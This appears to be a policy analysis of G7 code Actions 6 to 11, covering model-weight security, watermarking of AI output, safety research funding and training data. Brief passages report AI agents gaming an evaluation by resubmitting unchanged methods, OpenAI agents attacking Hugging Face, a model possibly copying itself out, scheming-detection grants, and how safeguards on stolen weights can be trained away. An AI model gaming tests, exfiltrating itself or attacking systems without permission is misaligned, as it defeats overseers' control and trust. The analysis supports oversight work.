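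The G7 could make Action 4 much more useful by adding one sentence saying that a developer should notify an organization within a few days of learning that the developer's model has entered the organization's systems without permission. This would fill the gap that both California and the EU have left. It would not force anyone to publish an unrepaired flaw and would reveal little intellectual property. OpenAI's 48-hour warning to New South Wales suggests that a developer with working monitoring could comply.

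## Protecting model weights and other secrets

Under Action 6, developers should protect their models from theft by hackers, burglars or employees. The action is fairly concrete, but it doesn't specify how strong the protection should be, and developers publish too little about their security for outsiders to judge how secure they are.

### The parts of Action 6

The heading lists physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. In a data center, physical security means guards, locks and control over who can touch the machines. Safeguards against insiders include watching for staff who might misuse their access, such as an engineer who suddenly starts copying files unrelated to her work.

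Action 6 also covers assessing risks, fixing weaknesses and regular review, but its most specific rules are about model weights. The G7 wants developers to limit access to weights to reduce the risks of "unsanctioned release" and unauthorized access. The code lists limiting access to unreleased weights as an example of how to protect against insiders.

The benchmark for the insider-threat program is the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, and this may be too low. A company decides how carefully to guard a trade secret based on how much losing it would cost the company. But if someone steals a model that can help build a weapon, most of the harm could fall on other people. A company that is careless with all its secrets would also meet the benchmark.

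### What a thief gets

Weights are worth stealing because they contain the result of all the expensive work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

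The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection against people using the model for hacking. Some run separately from the model and would not apply to a stolen copy, such as the classifiers that check users' requests and the stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. The stolen copy would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief could probably undo that with further training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe the same weakness in models that anyone can download.

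### RAND's five levels

RAND's five security levels provide a way to measure security, which Action 6 lacks. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They defined each level by the attackers it should withstand.

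| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | An insider-threat program, and software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
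| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

On this scale, much of Action 6 fits SL2, including the process for managing vulnerabilities. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and the insider-threat program first appears at SL3. A developer that takes the insider clause seriously should therefore aim for about SL3. But the code otherwise calls for security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances", and Action 6 doesn't mention foreign intelligence services, so a developer could decide that its circumstances require much less.

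The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. For the highest levels, some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others found unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

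RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for data centers, came out in May 2026. It gives developers a target to build towards, but its publication isn't evidence that any of them has reached SL5.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it studied included a commitment to secure the weights of more dangerous models.

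In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. ASL-3 is meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, while the previous level was meant to stop opportunistic thieves. Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorize access to the weights and allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers.

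One of these controls takes advantage of the size of the weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights take up two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries at most 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, and the security team could notice the unusual traffic and block it. Such a limit should also hinder a model that tries to copy itself out. Some of RAND's experts thought this method was extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic called its own version "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits over time.

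In RAND's terms, Anthropic was claiming something close to SL3. But it said it still had to improve its defenses against more sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop. It didn't claim it could keep out a determined state.

OpenAI announced stricter security in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the new controls, without further detail. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The pause is stronger evidence than the list that OpenAI takes the requirements seriously, because a company would otherwise have little reason to delay its flagship.

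Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. OpenAI had isolated risky tasks from the internet and from each other, reduced standing access rights, and begun using its own models to run simulated attacks on its defenses. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold. OpenAI made most of these changes to contain its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but some would also slow down a thief.

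By 1 September OpenAI considered Astra safe enough to release. *Path to Astra* says the model could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorized actions by itself. Theft arguably falls under the first risk, but the safeguards OpenAI describes for that risk are for people who use Astra through OpenAI's own service. None of the three posts specifies which attackers the weight protections should withstand, so readers cannot use them to place OpenAI on RAND's scale.

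### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see that Anthropic has named a type of attacker, but not whether its controls would stop one. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, a security researcher warns that where AI developers stand on RAND's scale is "not publicly stated anywhere", then gives her own estimate. Companies have also published little about how they keep their pledge to the White House to protect weights.

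RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A company could have a hundred good controls and still have its model stolen because someone left an extra copy on a poorly protected server.

Developers have a good reason to keep the details of their defenses secret, since a full description would help an attacker. But they could publish which attackers they aim to stop, and whether an outside security firm that tested their defenses thought they had succeeded. Neither would help a thief much. Action 6 requires only that developers review their security regularly, and they can do that by themselves.

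### Known leaks

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and on one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with researchers who applied for it, and a developer that shares copies this way depends on the security and honesty of everyone who receives one.

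These cases became known because the models appeared in public. A government that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A small number of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe, particularly from states.

RAND's list of attacks also includes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. This produces an imitation rather than an exact copy, but it doesn't require a break-in, because the imitator can get the answers through the same service that paying customers use. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, and Action 6 doesn't mention it.

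### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Action 6 also mentions algorithms, servers and datasets. Algorithms are probably the hardest of these to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can sometimes give it away in a short conversation. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to delay the theft of model weights for days wouldn't delay the theft of a few lines of code.

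The researchers listed 44 ways to steal such insights and proposed another five levels of security. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The highest two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on travel and remote work. The researchers mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge, so that few people know a whole method and each person learns only what their work requires.

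This would be a heavy burden for a research laboratory, and it conflicts with other parts of the code. The G7 encourages developers to share research on reducing risks (Action 8) and says they should let independent outsiders test their systems (Action 1). OpenAI's new outside assessors will see some of its source code and training data, which makes them useful but also increases the number of people who could leak that material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights justify this burden, and Action 6 offers no guidance on that decision either.

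### The security goal in the EU code of practice

The EU code of practice addresses the missing level of protection by requiring each developer to choose one. Signatories must state in a "Security Goal" which attackers their security measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and it must take account of their models' current and expected capabilities. This minimum resembles SL3.

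The company must then adopt the security measures listed in an appendix, or others that achieve the same purpose. It must also explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance. The EU code gives RAND's report on weights as an example of such guidance. If an outside firm has reviewed the company's security, the AI Office gets any available report, subject to confidentiality.

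A developer could still set itself a modest security goal, because the EU code doesn't explicitly require protection against states, even for the most dangerous models. But the developer must also show that the remaining risk from theft is acceptable, and the AI Office can question its reasoning. The G7 could borrow the EU code's first step by adding a sentence to Action 6 that asks developers to publish which attackers they aim to stop. The G7 wouldn't have to agree on a level of protection or set up an office to do this.

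### Publishing weights on purpose

Action 6 of the G7 code refers to "unsanctioned release", so a developer that deliberately puts its weights online for anyone to download doesn't breach it. Similarly, the EU code's security duties for a model end once the developer has published the weights. The EU code also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, presumably because a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker model.

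Critics of open release see this as a gap. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the public is in about as much danger whether a spy stole the weights or the company gave them away. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, also noted in a 2024 report that a company can't take back weights it has released. Under Action 6, one company could spend heavily on guarding a dangerous model while another published an equally dangerous one, and both would have followed the code.

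Supporters of open release can answer that a security rule exists to protect whatever the owner decides about releasing the weights, including a decision to publish them. RAND left published models out of its study for a similar reason, since there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. Özcan and colleagues credit open weights with enabling breakthrough research and giving more people access to powerful tools. NTIA points out that a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to the developer.

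The supporters are right about Action 6, because a ban on publishing weights would also cover thousands of harmless models. RAND thinks the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Developers should judge this in the risk assessment under Action 1, which doesn't mention open release. The G7 could add to Action 1 that developers should test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing its weights, since some people who download it will remove them.

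## Marking AI-generated content

Under Action 7, developers should mark what their systems produce so that people can recognize it as AI-generated. Outsiders can check this much more easily than they can check security, since anyone can generate an image, download it and look for a mark. In early 2025, most image generators left no mark that researchers could find. EU law has since made marking compulsory, from August 2026 for new systems and from December 2026 for older ones.

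### What Action 7 covers

The G7 wants developers to attach provenance data, or information about where content came from, "where appropriate and technically feasible". The data should identify the service or model but "need not include user information". A satirical picture of a president could therefore carry the name of the image generator without the name of the person who requested it. Leaving out the user's name also makes the data less useful to the police, who would learn which company's system made a fake but not who requested it.

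Developers should also "endeavor to develop tools or APIs" that let users check whether content came from the developer's system. (An API lets other software use a service directly.) The G7 presumably meant "users" to include people who see the content later, since they need the tool and the person who generated the content already knows where it came from.

The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a bank's chatbot. This clause is about conversations, so Action 7 does not explicitly call for a visible label on a fake photograph. In July 2023, seven AI companies had made a similar pledge to the White House about marking AI-generated content.

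### Signed metadata

The best-known way to attach provenance data is C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a flooded street. It writes a short record of which service made the picture and calculates a hash, a string of characters that identifies the picture. The company signs both with a secret key and stores them in the file as metadata. A newspaper can then use a tool to check that the signature belongs to a trusted company and calculate the hash again. If someone has altered the picture, the two hashes won't match.

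But the record is easily lost. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) notes that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically, to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A newspaper that found the flood picture on social media would then see no record, just as it would with most ordinary photographs. A valid C2PA record is good evidence of where a picture came from, but a checker can't conclude anything from a missing one. Under the standard, a checker can sometimes recover a lost record using a fingerprint or a watermark.

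### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it remains when the metadata is removed. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, or to the frequencies in a recording, that people can't see or hear. The report says a detector that knows the pattern can still find it after someone has cropped, resized or compressed the image, or taken a screenshot of it. Detection rates after each kind of edit would be much better evidence. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that some watermarking methods change individual pixels, while others change the mathematical form that software uses to compress images, which is sturdier but takes more computing power.

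A text watermark works by influencing the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. The watermark uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely.

In a simplified version, the key splits the vocabulary into two new equal groups, A and B, before every word. A writer who doesn't know the key will pick words from group A about half the time. Suppose the watermarked model picks them 60% of the time. The detector uses the key to count the group A words.

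| Length of text | Group A words expected by chance | Group A words expected with the watermark | Chance that unmarked text scores at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 5 | 6 | About 4 in 10 |
| 150 words | 75 | 90 | About 1 in 110 |
| 400 words | 200 | 240 | About 1 in 27,000 |

The bias is the same in every row, but chance becomes a less likely explanation for it as the text gets longer. A teacher who flagged every 150-word answer with 90 or more group A words would wrongly accuse about nine of every 1,000 students who had written their own. She would also miss almost half of the watermarked answers, because many would fall just short of 90. With 400-word answers, she could choose a cutoff that made both mistakes rare.

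Ordinary editing weakens the evidence. If an editor rewrote half of a 400-word press release, the expected count would fall from 240 to 220, and about 1 in 40 unmarked texts would score that high. The watermark is also hard to embed where only one word fits, as after "the capital of France is".

### How many image generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, which they picked mainly from top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store and popular models on Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then read each system's documentation, and its code where available, and ran the images through the detection tools they could find.

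The study found a machine-readable mark in images from 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, five of them through C2PA, and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both.

Only nine systems put a visible label on the image, and five of these let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Companies that charge for unlabelled images have a financial reason not to label every image.

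Eight of the ten systems from companies that had built their own model left a machine-readable mark, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems in the sample. But a developer's mark often didn't appear when its model ran elsewhere. The researchers found an invisible watermark in images from DreamStudio, Stability AI's own service, but none when they ran one of the company's models on Hugging Face.

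The count may be too low because the researchers could have missed watermarks that have no public detector. Meta, for example, claims to use an invisible watermark but hasn't released a way to detect it. Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked only at freshly downloaded images, so their figures don't show how many marks would remain after the images had circulated on social media.

### Anthropic's text watermark

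These figures predate the EU's marking duty, so they probably understate how many developers mark their output now. Anthropic, for example, signed the EU's code on marking and promised that Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 would mark their output from launch, according to its announcement, quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). That should include Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the marks apply worldwide.

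Claude's text carries a watermark, and its image files carry signed C2PA metadata. United Nations University notes that Anthropic announced nothing for audio or video because Claude doesn't generate either. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a way of estimating how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) adds that nobody can trace the mark to a person, organization or chat. This fits Action 7 closely, since the mark identifies the service but not the user.

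The mark can show that Claude was involved in producing a text without showing that Claude wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a statement a press officer writes herself could still carry the mark if she asks Claude to tidy or translate it. A university that treated a positive result as proof of cheating would therefore sometimes punish a student who had only asked for help with grammar.

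Anthropic has done less to let people check a text for themselves. It offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some other organizations, but not yet to ordinary readers. It plans to widen access, though some caution is fair because a public detector could also help people hide their use of AI. To meet Action 7, developers only have to "endeavor" to provide such tools, so a restricted detector is probably enough for now, even though most of the people the clause seems to be meant for can't use it.

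Some critics argue that watermarking must make text worse because it interferes with word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with the major providers, the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Bontcheva is defending her own work, but her argument is plausible, since watermarking can mostly be done by choosing between words that would do equally well. Watermarks are also least useful in very short texts, as the table shows.

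### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

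Exceptions include routine editing tools that don't substantially change the user's input. Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, a Polish report, also lists source code and messages exchanged only between machines, and notes that providers don't have to mark content from before August.

Professional users of an AI system are mostly responsible for the visible label. They must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) use the example of a deepfake on a family Christmas card. The company behind the image generator must give the image a machine-readable mark, but the family doesn't have to label it.

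The guidelines are also much more specific than Action 7 about telling people they are dealing with AI. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it should make the same disclosure whenever interaction is reasonably likely.

In June, the Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). This marking code is separate from the EU code of practice for general-purpose models. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that companies that sign the marking code can rely on its measures, while those that don't must show that their own methods satisfy the law. The code generally requires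 more than one layer of marking. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, which is consistent with the weaknesses of the two main methods. Metadata can carry a detailed, signed record but is easily lost, while a watermark stays in the content but can't establish as firmly who made it.

The AI Act's marking duty applies to AI systems, such as an app or a website, and not to the models inside them. A company that publishes only a model's weights therefore has no duty to build in a mark, although the Commission encourages it to. The Hiroshima code counts foundation models among its "advanced AI systems", so Action 7 seems to apply to that company directly. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the mark is best built into the model, because a handful of developers supply the models for a large number of apps. The output of those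 apps would then be marked unless their makers removed the mark.

### A common standard

Marks are much more useful if one tool can read all of them. In Action 10, the G7 encourages developers to make the standards for such marks "interoperable". C2PA comes closest to this for metadata. In the 2025 study, five systems from different companies (OpenAI, Adobe, Runway, Microsoft and Mistral) used it, and the researchers could trace the origin of images from four of them with the same public tool.

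Watermarks are further behind. Each developer that signed the EU marking code will use its own watermark, so a teacher checking whether a chatbot wrote an essay might have to run it through several detectors, if she could get access to them. The AI Act requires marks to be interoperable as far as technically feasible. But when the December deadline arrived, the EU was still drafting a common technical standard for marks, as well as rules for making detectors work together, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese report.

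Action 10 is well suited to making marks interoperable, because no company can do that alone. Three years after the G7 published the code, developers have a shared format for signed records but not for watermarks.

### Does "where technically feasible" still excuse much?

Action 7 of the code calls for marking content only where technically feasible, while the AI Act applies feasibility only to how effective, interoperable, robust and reliable the mark has to be. Covington reported that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also called feasibility an "objective notion" that doesn't depend on a provider's own resources. On that reading, a small company couldn't cite its own lack of money, but it could still argue that a method was too expensive in general, because Article 50(2) takes the cost of implementation into account.

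The condition "where technically feasible" gives developers little excuse for leaving images unmarked. Most of the companies in one study that had built their own model were already marking images in early 2025, and smaller companies can use open-source watermarking software. A developer could still argue that no mark survives everything people do to a picture. That would be a reason to combine methods, as the EU marking code requires, but not to skip marking. Developers that publish their weights have a better excuse, since they don't control what others do with the model. Even so, Meta has worked with other researchers on watermarks that a model adds while it generates the image.

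Audio is harder to judge. SynthID can mark recordings, but Rijsbosch and colleagues studied only images and expected other formats to be harder. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice asking for money can't see a label or run a detector, and a telephone line may carry only part of the sound that contains the mark. A developer of voice models could therefore reasonably claim that it can't yet protect people on the phone. It would have a much weaker case for not marking the audio files its customers download.

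The excuse that watermarking is still a research problem has weakened most for text. A developer could plausibly have said this about a chatbot's answers in October 2023, but Anthropic now watermarks text from its new models and says that several other major providers are doing the same. The excuse is no longer convincing for an essay of several hundred words. It still holds for a one-line reply, which has too few words for a detector to identify a watermark, and probably for much computer code, where the model has less freedom to choose between alternatives.

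## Research priorities, public benefit and training data

The three remaining actions cover decisions that developers make long before a release: which research to fund (Action 8), which problems to build systems for (Action 9) and what data to train them on (Action 11). The wording is strongest for research and weakest for data. Under Action 8, organizations "commit" to research on safeguarding privacy and intellectual property, but under Action 11 they are only "encouraged" to safeguard either.

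### What "prioritize" could mean

Action 8 lists research on AI safety and security in general, as well as on democratic values, human rights, the protection of children, bias and disinformation. Developers also commit to investing in tools that reduce risks and to managing the environmental effects of their systems. The G7 only encourages them to share the results.

The heading calls on developers to "prioritize" this work but doesn't specify an amount, a share of the budget or a baseline. Suppose a company increases its annual research spending from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the part spent on safety from $50 million to $90 million. Safety spending has risen by 80%, but its share of the research budget has fallen from 5% to 3%. The company and its critics could use the same accounts to disagree about whether safety had become a higher or lower priority.

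"Prioritize" could also mean that the safety team gets the computer chips when another team wants the same ones. This is probably closest to the word's ordinary meaning, but outsiders rarely see such decisions.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, almost four months before the code came out, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort, to be used over four years.

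Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got anything close to that share, based on interviews with half a dozen people who knew its work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024 both heads of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary on daily.dev.

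One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 5% a year or most of the pledged total in the fourth year. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow with later purchases. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it had promised 20 units, which would be only 2% of its total if that reached 1,000 units by 2027.

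OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. The pledge's four years don't end until July 2027. Kahn's sources showed that one team didn't get enough, which doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. But OpenAI disbanded the team it had created for the purpose, so it probably didn't mean to keep the pledge.

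The number was still useful because the staff could compare it with what they got. If OpenAI had promised only to "prioritize" their research, they could have complained about their budget but not shown that it was too small. After Leike left, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that relied more on testing current models, which would also count as research under Action 8.

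### Counting papers

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research, so outsiders count the papers it produces. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a count of papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list of papers, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The table also shows the index reviewers' grades for each company.

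| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total papers | Existential safety grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | D | C |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | F | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | F | D- |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F | D- |
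| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F | F |

The gap between the top three and the rest is too wide to be explained by how the papers were counted. Smaller differences mean less, because the count gives equal weight to minor and major papers and leaves out research that a company doesn't publish. It also isn't adjusted for company size. Anthropic nearly tripled its yearly output between 2023 and 2025, but the company grew so fast that safety could still have become a smaller part of its work.

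The count also covers only part of Action 8, because the institute's list of topics concentrates on extreme risks. A study of how chatbots affect children would fit the G7's list but probably not the institute's.

### The reviewers' grades

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the results. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

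The area closest to Action 8 is existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Two of its four indicators are published safety research and support for outside researchers. Companies did worst in this area. Anthropic had published the most papers but got a D+, because the reviewers were judging whether companies had a credible plan for controlling such systems. They doubted that research on reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning was enough, since "detection is not prevention". Action 8 covers only effort, so a developer can fulfil it and still get a D.

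The grades are opinions, and reviewers with other priorities might have graded differently. One information-sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, against building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

### Money for outside researchers

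The best-known joint effort to fund outside researchers, the AI Safety Fund, began in October 2023, the same month as the code. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund has a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Forum has managed the money since the previous manager announced its own closure in June 2025.

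The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects in its second round, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025). One grant went to Apollo Research for tools that detect AI agents scheming against their users or developers. Earlier funding helped develop a test of whether models can assist with dangerous work on viruses.

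These are useful projects, but $10 million is a small sum for these companies. OpenAI would use up the whole fund in about 20 days at the rate it was spending in October 2026 just to search its records for incidents.

Some companies also fund outside safety research separately. OpenAI promised $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers free use of their models, typically worth up to about $1,000 each. The Future of Life Institute also credits Google DeepMind with a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but the link it gives leads to a third party's website, so that figure needs confirmation. The institute found no grant program for outside safety research at the other six companies.

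### Automated safety research

An Anthropic study from August 2026 is a good example of the research that Action 8 is meant to encourage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, helping with harmful requests, social bias and leaking personal information. The last two are among the G7's research topics.

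For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on the small model for about half an hour and shared the results with each other. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score than an ordinary average would. With two tests, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, rather than 50%. A method that made no progress on either one of the tests would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

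The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviors. The improvements carried over to another test that the agents didn't know about, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the behaviors. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

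The comparison favors the agents because the people had one attempt each and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what the agents find.

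This works only where a good test exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose answers people can't easily check. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leading a developer to trust a model it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. Under Action 8, a developer could spend its whole safety budget on problems that are easy to measure.

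Any figure for safety research depends on what counts as safety. One of the study's ten failures is hallucination, where a model makes claims that its source doesn't support, but the Future of Life Institute leaves papers on hallucination out of its count.

### Does Action 9 belong in a safety code?

Unlike the other actions, Action 9 is about building AI rather than making it safer. Developers should give priority to advanced systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", such as the climate crisis, health and education. They should also support digital literacy and work with community groups to choose which problems to work on.

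The case for including public benefit in the code is that failing to build something useful also does harm. Companies have good commercial reasons to build tools for programmers and advertisers, but weaker ones to work on a disease that mostly affects poor people. A code that dealt only with danger would give them no reason to change their priorities. The preamble also lists seizing the benefits of AI as one of the code's aims, so the G7 never presented it as purely a safety document.

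One objection to Action 9 is that it could undermine the other actions. A developer that found a serious risk in testing could cite the patients its next model might help as a reason to continue. Action 9 also makes it easy for companies to look good. A company could fill its report with a cancer project that it had planned anyway, or with a climate project, and say little about its data centers' electricity use, which comes under Action 8.

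If the heading means that developers should build more advanced AI, it doesn't belong in a list of safety measures. But it may mean only that they should choose worthwhile problems for the systems they are going to build anyway, which is harmless and may do some good. This second reading is more consistent with the request to consult community groups. Even so, the restriction to "advanced" systems is strange, because a rural clinic may get more from a small program that reads X-rays than from the latest chatbot.

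### Training data and the law

Under Action 11, developers should manage the quality of their data so that their models don't pick up harmful biases. For example, a hiring model trained on a company's past decisions may learn to prefer men if the company did. The action also covers other people's rights. A model can memorize a phone number or a page of a novel and repeat it to a stranger, so the G7 suggests using privacy-preserving training methods and testing whether models reveal confidential data.

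On copyright, Action 11 encourages "appropriate safeguards", which doesn't help a developer decide whether it may train on a particular book. A US ruling from June 2025 is more useful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use and so didn't need their permission. But he ruled that fair use didn't cover the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

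Anthropic had downloaded the books before the code existed and evidently still had the files when it declared its support. In Action 11, only the sentence on complying with the law clearly applies. The settlement gives other companies a much stronger reason to check where their books come from. However, it is an agreement between the parties and doesn't bind other courts, which may see fair use differently.

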